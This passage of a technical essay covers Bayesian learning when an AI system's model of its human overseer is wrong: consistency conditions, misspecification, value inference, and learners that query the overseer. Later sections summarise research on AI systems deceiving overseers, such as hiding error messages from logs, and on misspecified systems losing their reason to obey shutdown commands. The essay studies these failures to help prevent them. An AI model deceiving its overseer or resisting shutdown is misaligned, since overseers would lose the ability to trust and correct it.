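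If the default were a normal curve, the expression would peak at the average score, and the estimate would converge. This seemingly technical choice therefore determines whether the learner ever finds θ. Diaconis and Freedman say that in problems with many unknowns "the prior can swamp the data", no matter how much data there is.

The example applies directly to an overseer who gives scores, but only by analogy to one who approves or rejects outputs. If the overseer approves an output when its quality exceeds a standard that varies around θ, the learner sees only which side of the standard each output fell on, and the theorem does not cover that case. A default model of the overseer's slips could still plausibly distort what the learner infers about the overseer's standard.

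Diaconis and Freedman recommend a check they call the "what if" method. Before using a prior, the statistician generates imaginary data from various possible truths and sees whether the posterior ends up somewhere sensible. A developer could do this with simulated overseers, but the check would cover only the overseers the developer thinks to simulate.

### Schwartz's condition

Lorraine Schwartz found the missing condition in 1965. Let f0 be the true distribution of an observation and D(f0, f) the Kullback–Leibler divergence of a hypothesis f from it. Schwartz's condition is that for every ε > 0,

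prior probability of {f : D(f0, f) < ε} > 0

It is the same requirement that, in the earlier results on almost weak merging, made the average prediction error go to zero.

Both failures above violate it. A capped overseer gives zero probability to runs of approvals that the true overseer produces, so its divergence is infinite. The strict overseer's divergence is 0.55 nats per verdict. In the location problem, the prior produces only distributions concentrated on separate points, and these have infinite divergence from any smooth curve.

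Schwartz proved that the condition guarantees weak consistency. Walker (2004), in *Modern Bayesian Asymptotics*, defines weak consistency using neighbourhoods of distributions that give nearly the same averages as the truth for finitely many bounded, continuous functions. Strong consistency uses neighbourhoods of distributions that are close to the truth in total variation or an equivalent distance.

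The proof compares two rates. Over n observations, the log-likelihood of hypotheses within ε nats of the truth falls at most about εn nats below that of the truth, so the ratio of the learner's probability for the data to the true probability can't shrink much faster than e^(−εn). Hypotheses outside a weak neighbourhood of the truth each get some average noticeably wrong, and their combined weight relative to the truth shrinks at a fixed exponential rate. If ε is below that rate, their share of the posterior goes to zero.

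Schwartz's condition is sufficient but not necessary. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* discusses models in which no prior can satisfy it. As a simple case, suppose the overseer approves exactly those outputs shorter than some cutoff. Any two cutoffs imply opposite verdicts on outputs whose lengths fall between them, so the divergence between the two is infinite, and a prior spread evenly over cutoffs violates the condition whatever the true cutoff is. The learner still finds the cutoff, because it must lie between the longest approved output and the shortest rejected one.

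### Spiky hypotheses that fit the sample

A posterior can be weakly consistent and still settle on hypotheses that are far from the truth. Barron and colleagues give an example in which this happens even though Schwartz's condition holds. The observations are numbers between 0 and 1, and the truth is the uniform distribution.

Half of the prior goes to smooth curves, each labelled by its Kullback–Leibler divergence θ from the truth, with θ between 0 and 1. The prior density of θ is proportional to e^(−1/θ). Every Kullback–Leibler neighbourhood of the truth therefore has positive probability, but the curves within 0.01 nats of the truth have a total probability below e^(−100).

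The other half goes to spiky densities. For each whole number N, the range is split into 2N² equal intervals, and each level-N density is 2 on half of them and 0 on the rest. Level N receives a share of the spiky half proportional to 1/N², divided equally among all possible choices of intervals.

After n observations, a spiky density that covers all of them fits 2^n times better than the truth, but only about one in 2^n spiky densities covers them all, so the two effects nearly cancel. With 100 observations in separate intervals at level N = 100, a fraction 0.78 × 2^(−100) of the densities cover the data, so the level as a whole fits 78% as well as the truth. The smooth curves do much worse. A curve at divergence θ loses about nθ nats in fit to the data and 1/θ in prior weight, for a total of at least 2√n.

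Barron and colleagues' bounds give figures for the times when the observations lean towards the lower end of the range, meaning that their sum is zero or negative after a standard transformation to a bell-shaped scale.

| Observations | Spiky half, relative to the truth (at least) | Smooth half, relative to the truth (at most) | Odds for spiky (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 × 10^(−4) | 7 × 10^(−9) | 59,000 to 1 |
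| 10,000 | 4 × 10^(−6) | 5 × 10^(−87) | 10^81 to 1 |

Such moments recur forever with probability one. At other times, a lean in the opposite direction typically improves the smooth curves' fit by only about n^(1/4) nats, too little to offset 2√n for long.

The posterior is still weakly consistent. A density with very fine spikes usually gives the interval from 0 to 0.3 a probability of about 30%, and its averages of smooth functions are about right. But each spiky density is at a total variation distance of 1/2 from the truth, because it is zero on half of the range.

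We can construct an exact counterpart that uses verdicts instead of numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose each output has infinitely many independent yes-or-no features, each present in half of outputs. A hypothesis of class k assigns a separate approval rate to each of the 2^k combinations of the first k features, with a uniform prior on each rate. Class k has a prior weight proportional to 1/(k + 1)². The real overseer ignores the features and tosses a fair coin. Class 0, which has a single rate for all outputs, is enough to satisfy Schwartz's condition.

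After 10,000 verdicts, half of them approvals, class 0 gives the record about 1/80 of its real probability, because the learner had to estimate the approval rate. Class 30 has about a billion combinations of features, so almost every output is the first with its combination, and the class predicts 50% each time. That gives the record its full probability. Classes with at least 25 features together have about 1/25 of class 0's prior weight, but the odds are now about 3 to 1 in their favour. After a million verdicts, the odds are about 20 to 1. As verdicts accumulate, the learner becomes more confident that the overseer has specific opinions about every kind of output, although the overseer has none.

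The learner's predictions are still correct. It predicts 50% for a new output because that output is also the first of its kind. Walker reports a related general result, that under Schwartz's condition alone, the average of the successive forecasts converges to the truth in the strong sense. A developer who needs only predictions might not care about the false beliefs, but one who inspects the learner's hypotheses to find out what the overseer values would be badly misled.

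Strong consistency requires a further condition that keeps rough hypotheses from gaining too much weight. Barron and colleagues require the prior probability of very rough densities to be exponentially small in n, and limit how many distinct shapes the remaining densities can take. Walker divides the hypotheses into small regions and requires the square roots of the regions' prior probabilities to have a finite sum, which is often easier to check. In the example with features, halving the weight with each added feature is enough. After 10,000 verdicts, the odds in favour of the overcomplicated classes then fall below one in 10,000.

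Walker reports that Diaconis and Freedman found estimates to be usually consistent for yes-or-no responses, though a constant probability of one half needs special attention. For numerical responses, the details of the prior matter more. *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1998) studies items with infinitely many yes-or-no features and a score that depends on those features plus normal noise. This closely resembles an overseer scoring outputs. If the prior within each class is a standard normal distribution, the estimates are consistent for every possible scoring rule. With flat priors, which may seem more neutral, the estimates are usually inconsistent.

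### Must a Bayesian be overconfident?

A learner facing any of these problems is certain in advance that it will succeed. Belot (2013) argues in *Bayesian Orgulity* that this is a defect in Bayesianism as an account of rationality, because the account requires a kind of arrogance.

One of Belot's problems is to work out, from digits seen one at a time, whether they encode a rational number. With verdicts in place of digits, the learner has to work out whether the stream will eventually settle into a repeating pattern, which is the same question. By a theorem like Doob's, the learner is certain that its probability for "yes" will go to 1 if the answer is yes and to 0 if it is no. But suppose the learner is open-minded, meaning that after any record, some continuation would push this probability above one half and another would push it below. Let two players build a stream, taking turns to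 add as many verdicts as they like. On each turn, the second player can push the probability above one half and then below it, so it never settles, whatever the first player does. The streams on which the learner succeeds therefore form a meagre set, and in this topological sense failure is typical. The learner still gives failure a probability of zero, just as it does when it estimates the bias of a coin.

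Topology is probably not the right standard here. The same second player could drive the share of approvals up and down forever, so a typical stream in this sense has no long-run approval rate. By that standard, it would be arrogant to expect a fair coin to land heads about half the time. But this reply does not fully answer Belot, who objects that the learner is equally confident on easy and hard problems.

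In *Essays on Learning and Induction*, Nielsen (2019) places Belot's charge in a line of criticism going back to Clark Glymour and John Earman, which holds that the theorems establish only what Bayesians believe about their own future opinions. The philosopher Simon Huttegger responds that the worry largely disappears if we read the theorem as a statement about long but finite records. The learner then expects to be close to the truth with high probability after enough verdicts, and it can need more of them for harder problems. Brian Weatherson accepts the argument against learners with a single precise prior but thinks that those who represent their uncertainty by a set of priors can escape it. Adam Elga points out that Bayesians' certainty of converging depends on countable additivity, and that those who give up this assumption may doubt that they will converge. The drawback is that without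 countable additivity, the learner who could not date the overseer's switch to rejecting everything never merged with the overseer.

Nielsen asks instead when convergence is guaranteed without the qualification "with probability one". For Bayesian updating, the prior probabilities of the propositions the learner comes to know must stay above some positive number. A growing record of verdicts meets this condition only if the learner gave the complete stream a positive probability from the start. The learner could do so if the overseer follows a fixed rule that is among the learner's hypotheses, but not if the verdicts keep involving chance, because the probability of the record then shrinks towards zero. Nielsen expects many people to find the requirement unacceptably strong, and suggests that Bayesians may prefer to give up the claim to objectivity.

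## When the learner's hypotheses leave out the real overseer

The priors that failed above still gave some probability to every neighbourhood of the truth, but many learners' priors do not. Their hypotheses are misspecified, meaning that the real overseer is neither among them nor a limit of them. For example, the learner that considered only approval rates of 90% and 50% had misspecified hypotheses because the real rate was 65%. More verdicts usually do not help. Jewson (2026) points out in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that when a model has finitely many unknowns, the influence of the prior fades as data accumulates, but the effect of a wrong model generally remains.

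### The closest hypothesis

Suppose the verdicts are independent and all follow the same distribution Q. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) shows that, under certain conditions, the posterior instead concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from Q.

The law of large numbers explains why. Take two hypotheses, A and B, and write D(Q, A) for the divergence of A from Q. As the number of verdicts n grows,

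(1/n) ln [A's probability for the record / B's probability for the record] → D(Q, B) − D(Q, A)

If A is closer to Q than B is, the log-odds of A against B therefore grow in proportion to n. When the real rate is 65%, the strict hypothesis (50%) is 0.05 nats from the truth and the lenient one (90%) is 0.23 nats away. So the log-odds for the strict hypothesis rise by about 0.18 per verdict on average, and the probability the learner assigns to it approaches 1.

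The closest hypothesis in this sense need not be the closest in percentage points. If the real rate were 72%, the lenient hypothesis would be off by 18 points and the strict one by 22, but the learner would still settle on the strict one. This is because the lenient hypothesis gives each rejection a probability of only 10%, so every rejection sharply lowers its log-likelihood. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended the theorem to problems with infinitely many unknowns. In these problems, the speed at which the posterior concentrates depends on how complex the set of hypotheses is and how much prior weight lies near the closest ones.

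### An overseer who gets tired

Suppose the overseer judges 100 outputs every morning, when fresh, and approves 90% of them, then judges another 100 every afternoon, when tired, and approves 50%. The learner doesn't model fatigue. It assumes a single fixed approval rate and initially treats every rate as equally likely.

The rate with the smallest average divergence is 70%, so the learner's prediction converges to 70%, which is 20 points too low every morning and 20 points too high every afternoon. These errors cancel out, so a single calibration check over all verdicts would not detect them. After 10,000 verdicts, the learner assigns 95% probability to rates between about 69.1% and 70.9%, although the overseer's approval rate is never in that range. The learner's average error stays at about 0.10 nats per verdict, so even almost weak merging fails.

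The prediction is wrong only because the time of day shows whether the overseer is tired. If fatigue occurred at random before each output, with no visible sign, 70% would be the best possible forecast.

Berk's theorem doesn't quite cover this overseer, whose verdicts follow one distribution in the morning and another in the afternoon. In 2009, Cosma Shalizi extended the result to observations that depend on each other or on time. His main condition is that each hypothesis's likelihood must fall relative to the truth's at a rate per verdict that converges. The prior must also give little weight to hypotheses whose rates take very long to converge, and some weight to hypotheses with finite rates. The posterior then concentrates on the hypotheses with the lowest rate, which for the tired overseer means 70%.

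The condition fails if the overseer's average behavior never settles. Suppose the overseer alternates between strict periods, with 50% approval, and lenient ones, with 90%, and each period is ten times as long as the one before. The share of approvals so far then keeps moving between about 54% and 86%, and the learner's prediction keeps moving with it.

### Two equally wrong hypotheses

When two hypotheses tie for closest, the posterior need not settle at all. Suppose the learner considers only approval rates of 25% and 75%, with equal prior weights, and the real rate is 50%. Each approval multiplies the odds in favour of 75% by 0.75/0.25 = 3, and each rejection divides them by 3. After any record, therefore,

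log-odds for 75% = ln 3 × (approvals − rejections)

Approvals and rejections are equally likely, so the log-odds follow a random walk with steps of ln 3, or about 1.1. With probability one, such a walk rises above and falls below every level infinitely often. The learner therefore alternates forever between being almost certain of one false hypothesis and almost certain of the other.

The learner quickly becomes overconfident. After 100 verdicts, one kind of verdict typically outnumbers the other by about ten, which gives odds of 3^10, or about 59,000 to one, in favor of one hypothesis. The learner has a 62% chance of being more than 99% sure of one of its hypotheses after 100 verdicts, and a 96% chance after 10,000. When it is that sure, its predictions are about 25 percentage points off.

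The swings also keep getting longer. Over a long record, there is about a 41% chance that the learner has favoured the same hypothesis at least 90% of the time, so a developer could easily believe that it had settled. Berk gives a similar example, in which the posterior stays within a set of equally good hypotheses but never converges to a fixed distribution over them.

Exact ties are rare, but near-ties behave much like them for a long time. If the real rate were 51%, the learner would eventually settle on 75%, but the expected surplus of approvals after n verdicts would be 0.02n, which exceeds the typical random surplus of √n only after about 2,500 verdicts.

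### Doing worse than the best hypothesis

In these examples, the learner ends up with the best of its hypotheses. With an infinite set of hypotheses, it may not. Grünwald and Langford, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, construct a case in which a Bayesian learner keeps making more mistakes than its best hypothesis, however much data it sees.

Suppose each output has infinitely many yes-or-no features, and each rule on the learner's list predicts the overseer's verdict from one of them. The learner turns a rule into a hypothesis by assuming that the overseer departs from it at some fixed rate, which is the same for every kind of output. One good rule errs on 20% of outputs. Each of the others is right only half the time on the 60% of outputs that are hard and always right on the rest, so it errs on 30% overall.

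After 1,000 verdicts, about 600 of which concern hard outputs, any particular bad rule has a 2^−600 chance of having predicted all of them correctly. But the list is infinite, and roughly the first 2^600 rules will include a lucky one that has. If prior weights fall slowly along the list, roughly as 1/k for rule k, this lucky rule has a prior weight not far below 2^−600. The good rule may have started with half the weight, but because of its 200 errors it gives the record a probability of only about 2^−722. After smaller corrections, the lucky rule ends up around 2^100 times as probable as the good one. Like any other bad rule, it then has only an even chance of being right about the next hard output. New lucky rules keep replacing old ones, and the learner's error rate stays near 30%.

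Giving the good rule more prior weight does not prevent this, unless it gets all of it. Grünwald and Langford prove that if the best rule errs at rate μ, the learner's error rate can stay at any level from μ up to nearly H(μ)/2, where

H(μ) = −μ log₂ μ − (1 − μ) log₂(1 − μ)

This limit is 36% for a best rule that errs 20% of the time and 14% for one that errs 5% of the time. They also show that the learner's long-run average error cannot exceed H(μ), which is 29% when the best rule errs 5% of the time.

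Theorems like Berk's usually require a set of hypotheses that is either simple or closed under mixtures, and this set is neither. Grünwald and Langford concede that statisticians mostly use this way of turning rules into probabilities for rules that output numbers, not yes or no. But one of their variants seems quite a realistic description of a human judge. In that variant, no rule could predict the overseer better than the good one, and the overseer departs from it only on hard outputs. The learner's only false assumption is that slips are equally common on all outputs, but its error still stays too high.

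Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a similar failure in simulations of ordinary regression. To put their example in terms of an overseer, suppose half the outputs are identical and always score exactly 0, while the rest vary in length and score 0 plus random noise. The learner predicts scores from length using polynomial curves of degree up to 50, and assumes that all scores are equally noisy. It gives substantial prior weight to the correct curve, a flat line at 0. But as scores accumulate, it moves to increasingly complicated curves and predicts badly.

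The easy outputs cause the trouble, even though they lie exactly on the correct line. Without them, the learner does very well. An average over many wavy curves can predict a narrow range of scores for the easy outputs and a wide range for the others, which no single hypothesis can do. By the logarithmic measure, this average predicts better than the flat line, so Bayes' rule favours the wavy curves, even though their predicted scores are further from the real ones. Grünwald and van Ommen caution that whether this happens with real data needs further study.

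### Learning more slowly

Their remedy is to let the verdicts count for less. The learner raises the probability that each hypothesis gives to the record to a power η, called the learning rate, before multiplying by the prior:

new weight ∝ prior weight × (probability of the record)^η

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the learner ignores the verdicts. In the example with lucky rules, a rate of one half is enough for the good rule to outweigh the lucky rule, because the good rule's 2^−722 becomes 2^−361 while the lucky rule's prior weight stays near 2^−600.

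The right rate depends on the unknown truth. Grünwald's SafeBayes method estimates it by testing several rates on the record. For each rate, it calculates the average loss of a single hypothesis, drawn at random from the current posterior, in predicting each next score. It picks the rate with the smallest total loss. Because it tests hypotheses one at a time, wavy curves that predict well only as a group have a high loss. In one regression example with 100 data points, SafeBayes chose a rate of about 0.4 and predicted well. Across the simulations, it did far better than Bayes' rule when the model was wrong and hardly worse when the model was right. Using Bayes' rule itself to choose the rate did not work.

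A lower rate also corrects some kinds of overconfidence. If the overseer sees ten nearly identical copies of every output and always gives them the same verdict, a learner that treats the verdicts as independent counts each judgment ten times. A rate of 0.1 fixes this. But Jewson notes that, in general, no single rate gives the right uncertainty about every unknown.

A lower rate also doesn't help a learner whose hypotheses are all poor. With the tired overseer, the learner still ends up at 70%. With the two hypotheses of 25% and 75%, the random walk continues in smaller steps. At η = 0.1, the learner is as overconfident after 10,000 verdicts as an ordinary Bayesian would be after 100. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2025) show in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* that if one of finitely many hypotheses is closest to the truth, a learner with a reduced rate ends up at the same hypothesis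 as an ordinary Bayesian.

They study a different kind of caution, in which the learner moves only part of the way from its old beliefs to the Bayesian update:

new belief = (1 − γ) × old belief + γ × Bayesian update

The fraction γ shrinks as verdicts accumulate, for example like 1/n. For finitely many hypotheses and independent verdicts from a fixed distribution, the learner's predictions provably converge to those of the closest *mixture* of its hypotheses. In the example with a real rate of 50%, the learner ends up giving 25% and 75% equal weight and predicting exactly 50%.

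Mixing fixed rates wouldn't help with the tired overseer, because any mixture still gives the same prediction in the morning and the afternoon. According to Grünwald and Langford, the mixture closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence can also make worse yes-or-no decisions than the best single rule, so a learner may estimate probabilities more accurately but make worse choices.

### Correct predictions and wrong values

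Developers often want to know what the overseer values, so that a system can act on those values where the overseer's judgment is unreliable. For this they need a model of how values lead to judgments. The usual one is a noisy-rational chooser, also called Boltzmann-rational, who picks the better of two options more reliably when the difference is larger:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(G(A) − G(B))))

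Here G is the value the overseer places on an option, and β measures how reliably the overseer chooses higher-valued options. If this model is right, the learner knows β, and the overseer sees everything relevant, then the choice probabilities determine G up to an added constant. The constant does not affect which option is best.

A wrong model can fit the choices perfectly and still give the wrong values. Suppose the overseer compares programs carefully, with β = 3, and essays in a hurry, with β = 0.5. In both cases, the better option is worth one unit more. The overseer picks the better program 95% of the time and the better essay 62% of the time. A learner that assumes β = 1 throughout can match both figures exactly, but only by inferring a difference of 3 units between the programs and 0.5 between the essays. By its estimate, the difference in quality is worth six times as much for the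 programs as for the essays.

Letting the learner estimate β along with the values does not solve the problem. Reversing the signs of both β and G leaves every choice probability the same, so the learner cannot use the choices to tell someone who usually picks what they like from someone with the opposite values who usually picks what they dislike. We reject the second description as absurd because of what we already assume about people, not because of the data. Sören Mindermann and Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2018 that nobody can learn both a person's values and their way of choosing without further assumptions.

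An example from Bervoets and colleagues shows that a learner can predict perfectly and still give the truth a low probability. Suppose the overseer likes short answers and picks the shorter one in two thirds of pairs. Somebody has mislabelled the data, so the learner expects an overseer who likes short answers to pick the shorter one only 10% of the time, and an overseer who likes long answers to pick the shorter one 90% of the time. A Bayesian learner becomes certain that the overseer likes long answers. The cautious learner eventually predicts exactly two thirds, but gives the truth a probability of only 7/24, or 29%. With correct labels, the Bayesian learner correctly concludes that the overseer likes short answers, and the cautious learner gives this a probability of 71%.

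### What the overseer does not see

A noisy-rational chooser may also be judging what they believe happened, which can differ from what did happen. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study an overseer who sees only part of what a system did and judges the outcome by what they believe about the rest. In their main example, a system installs software and the overseer reads the log. The system can add a command that suppresses error messages. If the overseer is not suspicious enough of a log without errors, a learner that assumes the overseer saw everything will infer that suppressing errors is good.

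In general, such a learner infers how good an outcome looks and treats this as how good it is. Lang and colleagues prove a result about systems that then act on the inferred values, for cases where what happened fully determines what the overseer sees. If the plan that looks best is not truly best, and a truly best plan does not look best, then the first must differ from the second in at least one of two ways:

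- **Deceptive inflation.** The overseer overestimates its results more, and it looks better overall.
- **Overjustification.** The overseer underestimates its results less, but the results themselves are worse. A system might, for instance, fill the log with unwanted detail to prove that an installation worked.

A natural response is to tell the learner what the overseer sees and believes. This helps, but the feedback may still not contain enough information. Suppose a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the system suppressed errors, and the overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that it did. The feedback then reveals only

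0.9 × (value without suppression) + 0.1 × (value with suppression)

If this equals 5, both values could be 5, or the first could be 4 and the second 14. A learner that chose 4 and 14 would have a strong reason to suppress errors, even with a correct model of the overseer and unlimited feedback. Lang and colleagues describe exactly which differences in value the feedback does not determine. They prove that when the feedback determines all of them, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

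They also tested the idea on two small simulated tasks with four settings in all. The standard method failed to find the best plan in any setting, while modelling what the overseer could see led to the best plan in three. They attributed one of these successes to luck because, according to their theory, the feedback was not enough to determine the answer.

An overseer can also see everything and still misunderstand it. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) model an output's real value as the sum of its features, each weighted by how much the overseer cares about it. The overseer's rating, however, uses the features they *believe* the output has.

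Their example concerns computer code with four features. Suppose the overseer assigns −10 to a security vulnerability, −3 to a syntax error, +1 to simplicity and +4 to validity. The overseer rates four pieces of code. One gets a rating of 4 because validity is the only feature the overseer notices, but it also contains a vulnerability. The other three pieces have no vulnerabilities, and their ratings determine the values of the remaining features.

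A learner that assumes the overseer notices everything sees vulnerable code get the rating that valid code deserves. It concludes that the overseer doesn't mind vulnerabilities, which reproduces all four ratings and will predict future ones correctly as long as the overseer keeps missing vulnerabilities. A learner that knows the overseer misses vulnerabilities avoids this conclusion, but it can't learn from the ratings how the overseer values them, because values of −10, 0 and +10 fit equally well.

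Suppose there is a fifth piece of code, with a vulnerability that the overseer notices, and it gets a rating of −6. The learner with the correct model of the overseer's beliefs now infers the right value, −10. So the overseer needs to catch some vulnerabilities, but not all of them. The learner that assumes perfect attention sees two pieces of code that look identical to it but have ratings of 4 and −6. Its least-squares estimate of the value is −5.

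Nobody has a complete list of the features an overseer cares about. Lang and Forré show that the learner can use a different set if it can represent both the true values and the mistaken ratings, and if the ratings determine all the values that matter. They suggest taking features from the internal activity of a capable AI model. One version of the model would imitate the overseer's limited understanding, perhaps because it was prompted to or because it came from an earlier stage of training. The developer would use that version to fit values to the ratings, then apply those values to the features that the full model detects. Lang and Forré call the imitation step the most speculative part, and they have not tested it. It is unclear whether a model asked to think like a person also represents the world as that person does, or only answers as they would.

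### Obedience and limited feedback

*Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017), by Smitha Milli and colleagues, is among the earliest work on wrong models of human judges. It compares a robot that always obeys with one that infers a person's preferences and acts on those. People sometimes give orders that don't serve their own preferences, so a robot with a correct model can do better by occasionally disobeying. That advantage shrinks or disappears if the model omits things the person cares about. Adding irrelevant features to the model does less harm, since it mainly makes the robot more obedient.

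Ryan Carey applied a similar argument to shutdown commands in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018). A system that is unsure what people value has a reason to obey such a command, because the command is evidence that continuing would be bad. Carey gave examples in which an error in the set of values the system considers possible removes this reason. If every hypothesis the system still finds plausible implies that it should continue, the command gives it no reason to stop. Berk's theorem makes this more worrying, because a misspecified learner can become more certain with every judgment it sees. Carey argued for systems whose obedience depends on one small, verified component rather than on a correct prior.

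*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) considers learners that receive comparisons from several imperfect sources. It proves that a standard method that treats all the comparisons as coming from an ideal judge can lose more value than necessary. The proof turns the problem into one where an adversary corrupts some of the data, so the result is a worst case rather than an estimate for ordinary human error.

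*Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) supposes that feedback is misleading on some share α of cases, and that two possible sets of values differ only on those cases. With a limited number of questions, even a learner that adapts its questions may be unable to tell which set is right, so it must lose at least a certain amount of value. If α is 1%, for instance, only about 100 of 10,000 randomly chosen questions concern those cases. This limit no longer applies if the learner can identify the cases and ask about them. That is a strong assumption, because knowing where the feedback is unreliable would already solve much of the problem.

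Errors in the learned values matter more once a system starts to optimise for those values. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats the resulting failures as decisions made with a misspecified model. Fitting existing judgments well is then not enough, because optimisation pushes the system towards outputs unlike those the overseer has judged.

### Richer hypotheses and sets of hypotheses

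The obvious repair is to add the missing hypotheses. A learner with separate rates for morning and afternoon would predict the tired overseer correctly, and one that allowed every fixed rate would find 50%. This is the best repair when somebody can guess what is missing, and Milli and colleagues' results suggest that including too many features is safer than including too few. But the larger set may also be misspecified, and Grünwald and Langford's learner failed even with infinitely many rules. Jewson warns that even some very complex models can be wrong, and that flexible models may be harder to interpret and compute. When the learner is inferring values, adding hypotheses can make matters worse because more of them will fit the same judgments.

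Another approach is to allow hypotheses that don't give exact probabilities. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to develop in 2020, uses sets of probability distributions as hypotheses. For example, a hypothesis might be only that the overseer approves each output with a probability between 50% and 90%. The tired overseer fits this description, although no fixed approval rate describes them. The system then chooses the plan whose expected value is highest in the worst case the set allows. The theory's guarantees require the real overseer to fit at least one of these partial descriptions, which is much easier than matching an exact distribution.

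The drawback is that predictions are less informative and the system is sometimes too cautious. Suppose a system knows only that the chance of approval is between 25% and 75%. It gains 2 if it acts and the overseer approves, loses 1 if it acts and the overseer rejects, and gets 0 if it does nothing. Acting has an expected value of −0.25 if the chance is 25% and 1.25 if it is 75%. A system that considers only the worst case does nothing, and if the real chance is 50%, it gives up an expected gain of 0.5 each time.

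An alternative is to minimise regret, the difference between what the system gets and what it could have got if it had known the truth. In the same example, regret could be as high as 0.25 if the system acts and 1.25 if it does nothing, so it acts. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues for using regret this way when training on human feedback, rather than protecting absolute value alone. With either method, someone still has to choose how wide to make the set, and it must be wide enough to contain the truth.

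### Detecting misfit

A developer who cannot list every possible overseer can at least check whether the learner's hypotheses fit the overseer's verdicts. Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with each other, so it does not check this. Suppose the overseer really approves 50% of the time, and the learner starts with equal weight on two hypotheses, 25% and 75%. If it sees 50 approvals in 100 verdicts, that count is nearly six standard deviations from what either hypothesis predicts, but the learner still gives them equal weight.

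A developer can detect the tired overseer just as easily by checking mornings and afternoons separately. The learner's 70% prediction implies about 70 approvals in a single morning, give or take five, but the overseer gives about 90.

Some of the repairs can also help detect a wrong model. SafeBayes picks a learning rate far below 1 only when the ordinary posterior fails to concentrate, so Grünwald and van Ommen suggest that it can serve as a rough check on the model. Bervoets and colleagues propose checking whether the cautious learner's beliefs settle on a single hypothesis. If they don't, and no two hypotheses make identical predictions, the model must be wrong. They leave open how many verdicts this test would need. Milli and colleagues looked at a robot's first few orders. A robot with a good model should agree with nearly all of them, since it has little evidence yet for overruling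 anyone, so early disagreement suggests that its model is missing something.

All these tests compare predictions with judgments, so they can only find errors that affect the judgments. The learner that saw ratings of 4 and −6 for apparently identical code would fail them only after the fifth rating. After four, its predictions matched every rating, although it had wrongly concluded that the overseer didn't mind vulnerabilities. Finding the error at that point takes evidence from outside the ratings, such as a security audit of the code the overseer approved.

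## Asking the overseer only when unsure

The merging theorems assume that the learner sees every judgment. In practice an overseer's time is limited, so the learner decides most cases itself and refers only some to the overseer. Its behaviour then affects what it learns, because it influences both which cases arise and which verdicts it sees.

### Disagreement about cases that never come up

Suppose a system chooses each day between writing a short answer and a long one. The overseer would approve 60% of the short answers and 90% of the long ones, but the system starts out expecting approval for only 30% of long answers, so it always writes short ones. Its forecasts can merge perfectly with the overseer's verdicts, because those verdicts cover only short answers, while its estimate for long answers stays at 30% forever. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves more generally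 that an agent learns the value of the plan it follows through strong merging, but not the value of plans it never tries.

The same problem affects circumstances that have not yet occurred. One model might predict that the overseer always refuses to let a system delete backups, and another that the overseer refuses unless the disk is full. Until the disk fills up, both models predict every verdict equally well, so Bayes' rule leaves the ratio of their weights unchanged. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that for every model and every event that has not happened yet, a prior over all computer programs contains a rival that behaves identically until the event and differently afterwards. If the rival takes 20 extra bits to describe, it starts with about a millionth of the original model's weight, and it still has that share after a billion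 verdicts if the event has not happened.

A learner could settle these questions by asking the overseer. Trying every action would provide the same information, but some actions, such as deleting the backups, would do damage. To rely on asking, the learner has to recognise when it needs to ask.

### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed a learner that makes decisions in the overseer's place and tries to make them as the overseer would. They call the overseer the demonstrator and the learner the imitator. The learner starts with a finite or countable list of models of the overseer, each with a positive prior weight. At every step it does the following:

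1. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule, using only decisions that the overseer made. Its own decisions don't count as evidence.
2. It ranks the models by weight. It keeps a model if the model's weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. The developer chooses α, and at most 1/α models can pass.
3. For each possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any kept model gives to that action, and takes the action with that probability.
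4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one. With the leftover probability, θ, it asks the overseer to decide.

Suppose α is 0.05 and three models have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so all three pass. They predict that the overseer will approve the current request with probabilities of 90%, 80% and 40%. The lowest probability of approval is 40% and the lowest probability of rejection is 10%. The learner therefore approves the request without asking 40% of the time, rejects it without asking 10% of the time, and asks the overseer the remaining 50% of the time.

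If the first model is correct, the overseer alone would reject this request 10% of the time. With the learner in charge, the total is 15%, because the learner itself rejects the request 10% of the time and the overseer rejects it in a tenth of the cases where the learner asks, which adds 5%. The probability of rejection therefore rises by a factor of 1 + θ, or 1.5. This is the largest possible increase as long as the true model is among those kept, because the learner then never takes an action itself with a higher probability than the overseer would, and asking adds at most θ times the overseer's probability.

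The learner asks only when the kept models disagree about the probabilities, so an unpredictable overseer does not by itself cause questions. If every kept model gives approval a probability of 50%, the lowest probabilities for each outcome add up to one, and the learner picks an outcome at random with those probabilities instead of asking.

### What the theorems guarantee

Let w be the prior weight of the true model, A the number of possible actions, and θ_t the probability of asking at step t. The main results all use the quantity

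s = A × (24/w + 12) / α³

The first theorem shows that questions become rare:

E[θ_1³ + θ_2³ + θ_3³ + ...] ≤ s

The learner may never stop asking completely. Asking with probability 1/√t at step t would satisfy the theorem for a large enough s, and the learner would ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps. The cubes appear because the learner gets evidence only when it asks. If it saw every decision, the expected sum of the squared disagreements between its kept models would be finite. Since it sees a decision only with probability θ_t, the proof shows instead that the sum is finite when each squared disagreement is multiplied by θ_t.

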